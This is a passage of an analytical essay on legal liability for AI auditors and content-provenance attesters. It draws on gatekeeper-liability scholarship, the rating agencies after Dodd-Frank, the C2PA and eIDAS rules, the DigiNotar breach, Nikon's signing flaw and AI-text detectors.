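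Negligence can give an auditor with few assets a stronger incentive to test than strict liability does. If courts agree that a careful auditor would run the test, an auditor that runs it owes nothing, while one that skips it has a 10% chance of losing everything. For the start-up, that is an expected loss of $250,000, more than the test costs. The test would have caught six flaws in ten, so patients could probably show that skipping it caused their loss. Under strict liability, the start-up has less reason to test because it would still have to pay for flaws it missed despite careful testing. But negligence has this advantage only if the court knows which test a careful auditor would have run, and AI evaluators often disagree about that.

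### A percentage of the harm or a multiple of the fee

In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, Partnoy (2001) proposed strict liability for accountants and other gatekeepers when documents used to sell securities contain important misstatements. Investors who won against the company would automatically win against its gatekeepers, however careful the gatekeepers had been. To keep the cost bearable, each gatekeeper would choose what percentage of the company's liability to cover, above a legal minimum, making its role closer to insuring the company than policing it.

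The main attraction of strict liability is cheaper litigation. American securities law lets many gatekeepers defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but what a court will accept is hard to predict. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued a rule listing relevant factors, and Partnoy knew of no court that had dismissed a claim because of that rule. The drafters of the original securities laws considered strict liability but dropped it after intense opposition, particularly from underwriters.

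John Coffee, another law professor, also wanted strict liability but would cap it at a multiple (for example, ten times) of the highest annual revenue the gatekeeper had recently earned from the client. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, sets out Coffee's reasons. The four dominant accounting firms might not compete to accept more than the minimum percentage, and even a modest percentage of a huge loss could bankrupt one of them. Managers might also prefer a gatekeeper with little at stake because it would be easier to talk into risky practices.

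Partnoy objects that Coffee's cap is unrelated to the size of the harm. It would also cause arguments about what counts as revenue. Among 1,240 American companies, the average audit fee was $1.3 million and the average consulting fee was $3.2 million, so a cap of ten times revenue could be $13 million or $45 million, depending on whether consulting fees count. A further objection, that auditors would take too much care over small frauds, is weaker, because if the multiple is only a ceiling, an auditor would owe little for a small fraud.

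Partnoy's percentage plan would be harsher on auditors mainly in very large frauds. Average settlements in securities class actions were then about $15 million to $25 million, and 5% of that is roughly $1 million, far below ten times the average audit fee.

The two plans look like this for the scan reader, assuming that all the victims can claim and that the auditor charges $400,000:

| Rule | Auditor's bill for a $50 million failure | Average saving from the extra test | Does the $200,000 test pay? |
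|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the harm | $2.5 million | $150,000 | No |
| Ten times the fee | $4 million | $240,000 | Yes |
| 10% of the harm | $5 million | $300,000 | Yes |
| No limit | $50 million | $3 million | Yes, if the auditor could pay |

Neither plan works well for a catastrophe. Suppose a frontier model could do $1 billion of damage. Liability of ten times a $400,000 fee would be only $4 million, so the auditor would have no financial reason to run a $1 million test that prevented $60 million of expected harm. If the auditor were instead liable for 5% of the damage, it would owe $50 million, which few specialist evaluators could pay.

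Partnoy's percentage could still help hospitals choose between audits. An auditor that covers 20% of a developer's liability shows more confidence than one that covers the minimum, and a hospital manager can understand the percentage without knowing how to test software.

### Fees set for the worst client

An auditor that faces more liability will charge more. Hamdani (2003) warned in *Gatekeeper Liability* that these higher fees may drive away honest clients but not dishonest ones.

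Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are reckless, and auditors cannot tell them apart. A careful developer's system has a 1% chance of causing a claim after it passes, and a reckless developer's has a 15% chance. An auditor liable for $5 million per claim adds the average expected cost, $400,000, to every fee. A careful developer then pays $400,000 to cover an expected cost of $50,000. If the certificate isn't worth the extra money to careful developers, they leave, and the auditor has to add $750,000 to the fee of each reckless developer who remains.

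The outcome then depends on how badly those developers need certificates. If nobody would buy from them otherwise, they pay, and auditors certify only the worst systems. If the certificate is worth less than the new fee, they leave too and the market collapses. If every developer needs a certificate badly enough, nobody leaves at any stage. Langenbucher attributes these three outcomes to Hamdani.

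This is a bigger danger for voluntary certificates, such as those from California's independent verification organisations, because a careful developer with a good record can do without one. Under a compulsory scheme such as the one in Illinois, that developer has to stay in the scheme and overpay.

Hamdani also recognised that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor clients and stop their misconduct. Monitoring also helps with the pricing problem, because an auditor that finds warning signs can charge more or refuse the job. Partnoy gives the example of Ernst & Young, which received warnings about an accounting scheme at its client HealthSouth nearly a year before it came to light. Its partners could not confirm the scheme, but the warnings were relevant to how much liability the firm was taking on.

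Coffee's cap makes it harder for an auditor to charge a suspicious client more, because a higher fee raises the auditor's maximum liability. Under a percentage rule, the auditor could raise its fee without increasing its liability.

### Does strict liability suit AI auditors?

Langenbucher thinks the usual objections to strict liability are stronger for AI, where auditors see only part of a system and have to predict how it will behave. In a summary of the argument, Langenbucher adds that AI auditors could face lawsuits they cannot reasonably defend.

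The scan-reader example supports this objection if liability is uncapped. An auditor that runs every sensible test still passes a flawed system 4% of the time, so its expected liability would be $2 million per audit, five times its fee. It would have to charge far more or stop auditing.

The best reply is that unsettled methods are also a reason to prefer strict liability, since courts would not have to decide which tests a careful auditor would have run. With liability capped at $3.4 million, the unavoidable 4% would cost the auditor an average of $136,000 per audit, which it could plausibly add to its fee.

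Limited access does not always excuse an auditor that misses a flaw. Kraakman's gatekeeper has power because it can refuse to cooperate. An auditor that is liable for hidden flaws has a strong reason to demand access to the model without its safety filters, or to turn down the job if the developer refuses.

In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Eckstein and Shapira (2024) want courts to rethink a doctrine that protects gatekeepers from lawsuits, and to let shareholders see documents about gatekeepers' work. Courts sometimes apply the doctrine, *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault"), which can stop a company that took part in wrongdoing from suing its adviser over it. If a developer's managers hid bad test results and its auditor carelessly missed them, the doctrine might protect the auditor even after the developer went bankrupt and its creditors needed the money.

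The reply to Langenbucher is most convincing for statements of fact. An auditor controls whether it tested version 4.2 and whether it ran 3,000 scans, so strict liability for misstating either would rarely punish a careful firm. The reply is much less convincing for a judgement that a system is good enough, because even excellent auditors will sometimes get that wrong.

### When rating agencies refused to be named

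Credit rating agencies have already shown how attesters may respond to more liability. A company that sells bonds to the American public files a registration statement with the SEC. Experts who consent to appear in it can be liable for important misstatements under Section 11 of the Securities Act. For years, an SEC rule exempted rating agencies from this liability, even when a statement included their ratings. Congress repealed the exemption in July 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank financial reform act.

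The agencies responded by refusing to let companies include their ratings in registration statements. According to *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015), the market for asset-backed securities (bonds backed by pools of loans) froze. The SEC then suspended the change for those securities. The new liability still applied to ordinary corporate bonds, but the agencies' refusal kept it from having much effect there either.

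AI auditors could do the same. If only four firms can do the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 and all four refuse to sign because of the liability, the state will have to relax its rules or penalise developers who cannot find an auditor. A legislature that requires an attester's signature therefore has to offer terms that enough competent attesters will accept. The agencies might have accepted capped liability, but Congress did not try that.

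Dodd-Frank also made it easier to sue agencies for fraud. Investors now had to show only that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation. Dimitrov and colleagues consider this change and the SEC's wider powers to punish agencies more important to their results than the repeal of the exemption.

"Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings" examined corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012 and found that agencies became more cautious after the Act but no more accurate. Holding other factors constant, the odds of a rating below investment grade were 1.19 times as high after the Act. The odds of a false warning, meaning a low rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, which cut a bond's price by an average of 1.023% before the Act and 0.654% after it.

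Dimitrov and colleagues explain this by pointing out that an agency may get into trouble for rating a bad bond too highly, but hardly anyone sues over a low rating on a good one. An AI auditor would face the same imbalance. Patients may sue if it wrongly passes the scan reader, but if it fails a good one, patients whose tumours the software would have found will probably never know.

This evidence has two weaknesses. A low rating can be correct and still count as a false warning, because many risky bonds do not default within a year. Langenbucher also notes that the easier standard for lawsuits had limited effect in practice, which makes it less certain that fear of lawsuits changed the ratings.

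Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2022), in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared price reactions to downgrades before the financial crisis with those after Dodd-Frank. Downgrades became more informative for simple bonds, but not for bonds issued by financial firms or by companies with many lines of business or locations. They treated the crisis as a separate period because the business cycle can affect how informative ratings are, and found that prices reacted most strongly during the crisis. Dimitrov and colleagues included the crisis in the period before the Act, which may explain part of the disagreement, although they tried to control for the economy.

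The finding about complexity is discouraging for AI, because a large AI model is probably more like a complicated bank than a company with one line of business. Jankowitsch and colleagues reason that complex companies cost more to investigate, so the new pressure was not enough to make thorough work worthwhile.

Attesters' liability can also harm their clients. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) reports that after Dodd-Frank, companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less than similar companies without ratings. Small AI developers that expect to pass an audit only narrowly might similarly hold back products, including good ones.

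### Limiting the bill

The EU chose a milder rule for rating agencies. Article 35a of its rating-agency regulation makes them liable for intentional or grossly negligent misconduct. The EU also supervises the agencies, makes them disclose their methods and requires some rotation among them. A similar rule for AI would give auditors less reason to refuse work but would do little about ordinary carelessness. An auditor that skipped the $200,000 test would owe nothing unless a court considered the omission gross negligence.

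Germany's rule for company auditors is a better starting point because it still holds them liable for ordinary negligence. When Germany raised auditors' liability to their clients after the Wirecard fraud, it removed the caps on damages entirely for gross negligence. German scholars whom Langenbucher cites disagree about whether this will deter bad audits. A similar rule for AI auditors could let patients claim up to $4 million in total for carelessness, and an unlimited amount if the auditor signed for tests it never ran. But every badly injured patient would have a reason to allege gross negligence, and trials over whether the negligence was gross could be long.

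*Proportionate shares* would make each defendant pay only for its own part in the harm. That suits AI systems that several firms have checked. In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch criticises earlier research for assuming that only one gatekeeper works on each deal, when several often depend on one another. Suppose a court puts 80% of the blame on the developer, 12% on the auditor and 8% on a security tester. The auditor owes $6 million, enough to have made the extra test worthwhile. But if the developer is bankrupt, the patients can recover at most $10 million of their $50 million. The parties may also spend heavily on arguing over percentages at trial, which a fixed share like Partnoy's would avoid.

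*Minimum capital* would ensure that an auditor has something to lose. A requirement of $3.5 million would be just enough to make testing worthwhile for the start-up, if all the victims could claim. But it would also keep out small specialists. And a firm with twenty clients could face several claims at once if it used the same faulty method for all of them.

*Compulsory insurance* requires less money upfront. With a $5 million policy and a single cap at the same amount, the insurer expects to pay $200,000 per audit if the auditor runs the extra test and $500,000 if it doesn't. If the premium reflects that difference, running the test costs the auditor $200,000 but lowers its premium by $300,000. If the insurer charges every auditor the same, an auditor that skips the test saves $200,000 and the insurer bears the extra risk. Partnoy warned that gatekeepers who could insure all their risks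 would have no reason to be careful.

A deductible would not solve this for the start-up. A deductible alone would make the test worthwhile only if it exceeded $3.3 million, which is more than the firm owns. The insurer therefore has to know whether the auditor ran the test. A law that requires auditors to buy insurance should also require them to keep test logs that the insurer can inspect before setting the premium.

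## Who answers for a false mark of origin?

Suppose an insurer receives an AI-generated image of a roof torn open by a storm. The roof is intact, but an icon on the screen shows that a camera signed the file, so the insurer pays the €40,000 claim without sending anyone to look. At least four parties helped put that icon on the screen, and the insurer may have no contract with any of them.

### From the camera to the screen

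A leading standard for such marks comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls them Content Credentials. A camera that follows the standard holds a private key, a secret number that no other device should have. When it takes a picture, the camera computes a hash of the image, adds statements about how it made the file, and signs the result with the key. Anyone with the camera's public key can check the signature, and if even one pixel has changed since, the image no longer matches the signed hash. An AI image generator can sign its pictures in the same way.

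A public key alone doesn't reveal who owns it, so a certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the key to a particular product or company. Anyone can set up as an authority, so C2PA keeps a list of those it accepts. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that approved products must use a certificate that leads back to an authority on this list, and that approved viewers, the websites or programs that check the signature and show the icon, must consult the list. A viewer should also check whether the certificate has been revoked.

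If every step works, the insurer learns which product signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the storm damaged the roof. A genuine camera will sign a photo of a staged scene, or of a sharp print of an AI image held in front of the lens. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that the system is not meant to determine directly whether content is trustworthy. It works much as a commissioner of oaths does, who certifies that a person swore a statement but not that the statement is true. A missing mark also proves little, since many cameras don't sign files and a screenshot doesn't keep the signature.

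### Presumed at fault

The European Union's eIDAS Regulation already has a liability rule for companies that issue digital certificates, which it calls trust service providers. Under Article 13, a provider must compensate any person or company it harms by intentionally or negligently breaking the Regulation's rules. The victim needs no contract with the provider, which removes the obstacle that defeated the claims of Ultramares and, in the German courts, Elisabeth Schmitt.

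The provider's status determines who has to prove fault. Someone harmed by an ordinary provider must prove that it acted intentionally or negligently. A *qualified* provider, one that a national supervisor has approved and put on a public list, is presumed to be at fault unless it proves otherwise. Even with this presumption, on the wording of the article, the insurer would still have to show that the provider broke an obligation and that the breach caused the €40,000 loss.

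The better-supervised companies are treated more harshly, but they also get legal and commercial benefits. A qualified provider may display an EU trust mark, and a signature made under the rules for qualified certificates has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. In return, the provider must pay for an outside audit at least every two years, report serious security breaches within 24 hours, and have enough money or insurance to meet claims. The Regulation leaves the amount to national law. It also shares a weakness with other audit regimes, because the provider pays its own auditor and gets notice of planned audits, though the supervisor can order an extra audit at any time.

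Providers can narrow their liability by limiting how a certificate may be used, provided they tell customers in advance and outsiders can recognise the limit. If an authority restricted its certificates to transactions under €10,000 and the viewer displayed that figure, the insurer would probably lose its claim over the roof. Evrotrust, a qualified provider, explains in *Liability* that it places such limits in its terms and conditions. A clause there informs the customer, but an insurer looking at an icon would not see it. If courts apply the recognition requirement strictly, it is therefore an improvement on the disclaimers that audit firms adopted after the Bannerman case.

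Applying Article 13 to signed photographs is an inference. The Regulation covers certificates for electronic seals, which let a company sign as a company, and a camera maker's certificate could be one. But the authorities behind Content Credentials don't have to become qualified, so an insurer would most likely have to prove fault under the ordinary rule.

### What C2PA asks for

C2PA's own rules are newer and lighter. According to C2PA (2025), the official trust list dates from version 2.0 of its standard, in January 2024, but until recently the list in use was an unofficial one that C2PA kept internally. Certificate authorities now get on the official list through a public conformance programme, which opened in June 2025. Any authority can apply if it follows C2PA's certificate policy, and listed authorities can issue certificates only to approved cameras, editing programs and AI tools.

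Applicants to the C2PA conformance programme sign a legal agreement with C2PA and submit evidence such as diagrams and documentation, according to Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. Slides on the programme from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) list four planned levels of assurance for products. The interim version offered two and relied on self-assertion, in which applicants described their own security. The plan was to move towards independent attestation later, according to presentation notes in Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025).

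Starting with self-assessment is defensible for a voluntary standard that charges no licence fee, since compulsory outside audits might have kept small camera makers and open-source projects away. But C2PA says its public list of approved products "conveys confidence in the implementation and its security to the public". If that confidence rests on the maker's self-assessment, the public is getting something closer to a warranty from the maker than a third party's opinion. European law requires an outside assessment before a provider can call itself qualified.

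The larger difference is who can enforce the rules. C2PA can hold its applicants to the agreements they signed. The insurer signed nothing, so unless an agreement gives outsiders rights, it would have to sue under ordinary national law. The defendant would then make the familiar argument that it had never heard of the insurer. A court could use the rules of C2PA's programme as evidence of what a careful company does, which helps the insurer but doesn't reverse the burden of proof.

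### The certificates that DigiNotar didn't issue

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a collaboration among notaries. It certified websites and electronic signatures rather than pictures, but the chain of trust was similar. The browser took the place of the viewer and had its own list of trusted authorities.

According to *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's final report on the case (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached its certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July. It revoked the false certificates it knew about, hired a security company and believed it had contained the problem.

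DigiNotar had missed a false certificate for Google's websites. Somebody posted it online on 28 August, forty days after the company detected the break-in. By then, attackers had been using the certificate for weeks to pose as Google, which let them intercept traffic and possibly collect passwords. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and 298,140 internet addresses affected by the attack, 95% of them in Iran. Both counts are rough because the list of certificates was incomplete and several people can share an address.

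The list of fraudulent certificates was incomplete because DigiNotar's records were incomplete. The intruder had taken over all eight certificate servers, and DigiNotar generally kept its logs on those servers. The intruder could therefore alter the logs, so Fox-IT could not treat a clean log as a sign that nothing had happened. DigiNotar also had almost no record of when staff had used the smartcards that activated its signing keys.

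This is the best argument for reversing the burden of proof. An Iranian user trying to prove negligence would have needed evidence the intruder had deleted or DigiNotar had never collected. If DigiNotar had been required to prove its care, the missing evidence would have counted against it, and it would have had a reason to store its logs somewhere safer. Audits had not been enough. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Fox-IT's interim report (Prins, 2011), mentions that another security firm regularly tested and audited the company.

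The sanctions came quickly. Because nobody could rule out more false certificates that looked real, the industry's standards required software makers to remove the affected authorities from their trust lists. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* observes that distrusting all of DigiNotar's certificates effectively put it out of business. The Dutch regulator ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September, according to Rechtbank Rotterdam's *ECLI:NL:RBROT:2013:CA1010* (2013), and a court declared the company bankrupt six days later. Honest customers, including the Dutch government, also suffered because their genuine certificates became worthless.

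The money recovered went to DigiNotar's buyer, not to the victims of the interception. VASCO, an American security company, had bought DigiNotar in January 2011. An Amsterdam court found that the seller had not taken all reasonable steps to secure the systems, despite guaranteeing in the contract that it had, and ordered it to return the €3.7 million price, Advocatie reports. VASCO's *Form 10-K* for 2015, its annual report to American investors, puts the July 2014 judgment at €4.1 million plus interest, including other contract claims and some costs. The parties settled that November for €2.3 million. VASCO had recorded a loss of $6.1 million from discontinued operations in 2011.

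VASCO's report also mentions a possible claim by the bankruptcy trustee against DigiNotar's former directors, but describes no claim by users in Iran. Even with a perfect case, those users would have struggled to collect much. Compensation of €20 for each affected address would have come to about €6 million, well above what VASCO had paid for the company. Reversing the burden of proof compensates victims only if someone has also ensured that there is money to pay them.

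### A pug in a cockpit

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Eight days later it confirmed a flaw and began to shut the service down.

The photographer Adam Horshack found that the Nikon Z6 III's multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture, would accept an image from a camera that doesn't sign its images. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he later used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an airliner, converted it into Nikon's raw file format and grafted it onto a file from a second, uncertified camera. He then used multiple exposure mode on the certified camera, which signed an exact digital copy of the AI image, and verification tools validated it.

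Suspending the service stopped new users from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's online service. In September, Nikon told users it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could.

The false pictures still passed because the available checking tools had code for detecting a revoked certificate but didn't run it by default. When someone forced the check, Horshack's images failed, as they should have. heise online's *Photo news* also reports that other checking sites kept accepting them. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, a widely available tool, to turn the check on by default.

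Horshack was demonstrating a flaw, not selling fake news pictures, so the clear losers were Nikon's early customers. Nikon apologised for the inconvenience and told them that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer counted as proof of origin. A photographer who had signed a genuine picture of, say, a police beating during those weeks now had a signature that a careful viewer would reject. DigiNotar's honest customers had the same problem, because nobody could revoke only the bad certificates without knowing which they were.

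### Dividing the blame

By inference from these two cases, the fairest rule seems to be that each party in the chain answers for the part it controls.

| Party | What it vouches for | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the camera or AI tool | This product made the file as stated | Letting someone slip in a file from elsewhere |
| Certificate authority | This key belongs to this maker or product | Issuing certificates to impostors, or failing to revoke bad ones |
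| Keeper of the trust list | This authority met the published rules | Admitting or keeping an authority that plainly broke them |
| Viewer | The signature is valid and the certificate still counts | Skipping a check, or hiding that it skipped one |

Suppose the fraudster with the false roof used a flaw like Nikon's. Even a qualified certificate authority could avoid liability by showing that it gave the certificate to a genuine camera. Article 13's presumption would therefore apply to the wrong party. The insurer cannot see the camera maker's files, which hold the useful evidence, such as whether anyone tested multiple exposure mode before release. That is a good reason to extend the reversed burden to makers who sell signing as a feature. In Nikon's case, the same company made the camera and ran the service that put certificates on it.

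If the insurer checked the photograph after the revocation and its viewer still showed a valid mark, most of the blame would shift to the viewer's provider, but some should stay with the insurer. It relied on a mark that did not certify the roof's condition when it paid €40,000 for roof damage. A judge halved Manchester Building Society's damages because of its own risky strategy, and a court might well do the same here.

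The keeper of the trust list is the hardest party to make liable. It checks less than anyone else but could face claims over any picture in the world, and a ruinous judgment against it would shut down the whole system. Holding the keeper to its own published rules, with a cap on damages, is probably as far as the law can usefully go.

### Detectors work with odds

An AI-content detector looks for statistical patterns in a text or picture to estimate how likely it is that AI made it, without a signature to check. A valid signature can mislead, but producing a false one takes a stolen key or a flaw, whereas a detector makes mistakes even when it works as designed.

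Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of human writing. A university that runs 10,000 honest essays through it will make 200 false accusations. If students also hand in 500 essays written by AI and the detector catches 90% of them, it flags 650 essays in total, and almost a third of the accusations are false. If only 100 essays came from AI, more than two-thirds are false. A student who hands in 40 honest essays over a degree has about a 55% chance of being falsely accused at least once, assuming the errors are independent. The errors may instead depend on how a student writes, in which case fewer students would be accused, but some of them repeatedly.

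Advertised accuracy doesn't show the false-positive rate. A detector that classifies 980 of 1,000 texts correctly is 98% accurate. If people wrote 500 of those texts, it may have wrongly flagged anywhere from none to 20 of them as AI-generated.

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado over its claim that its AI-text detector was 98% accurate. The FTC's complaint cited independent tests in which the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Flipping a coin would score about 50%. Workado had said that it developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing.

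The FTC finalized its settlement with Workado on 28 August 2025, according to *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may no longer advertise the accuracy of its detectors unless it has ["competent and reliable evidence"]. In effect, the company has to prove an accuracy figure before using it, which comes close to reversing the burden of proof.

 The FTC order protects future customers, though it offers little to an author whom the detector has already accused.

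Detector companies should answer for the error rates they publish, including what they say about the kinds of writing they tested. They should not have to pay for every false accusation, because even an excellent detector produces some. A university that expels someone over a single score should answer for that decision itself, because it chose to treat a probability as proof.

### The AI Act's marking duties

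Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make AI generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect its origin. The marking must be effective and reliable as far as technically feasible. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though the rules are lighter for evident art and satire. The Act as passed in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In December 2025, the European Commission published the first draft of a voluntary code of practice, which is meant to explain how companies can meet them.

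These duties produce marks but don't create a third-party attester, because each generator's maker labels its own output. The Act gives injured people no right to damages, so the insurer in the false-roof case could report a generator that left its pictures unmarked but would need another law to recover its €40,000. Professional forgers can also choose a generator whose maker ignores the Act, so the lack of a mark will remain weak evidence that a picture shows a real scene.

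### Would anyone still offer a free checker?

Many of the tools that check signatures are free, and some are open source. A reversed burden of proof could deter their developers. Even a careful volunteer would need records that proved they had been careful, and a lawyer to present them. The American notary with the forged seal had an insurer to pay for her defence, but a volunteer without one might take the tool offline. Newspapers could buy a replacement, but most readers would stop checking signatures.

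But the false Nikon pictures kept getting through free tools after the revocation. Exempting these tools from every duty would leave their providers, the last link in the chain, with no legal reason to improve them.

European law already contains most of a compromise. The eIDAS Regulation defines a trust service as one normally provided for remuneration, and it reverses the burden of proof only for providers that have sought qualified status. The revised Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A legislator could similarly presume fault by companies that sell certificates, sell signing as a feature or advertise an official title, while leaving volunteers under the ordinary rule.

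Whether a tool is exempt from liability should depend on whether its provider operates commercially, not on whether the tool is free. A social network that shows a verification icon to hundreds of millions of people doesn't charge them for it, but it earns money from their attention and can afford to keep logs and buy insurance. An exemption for all free tools would cover the viewing software that most people use.

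Volunteers could still have one duty, to show what their tool didn't check. Adding "revocation not checked" beside the pug's valid signature would have taken very little work, and it would have given an insurer about to pay €40,000 a reason to run the check or send someone to look at the roof.
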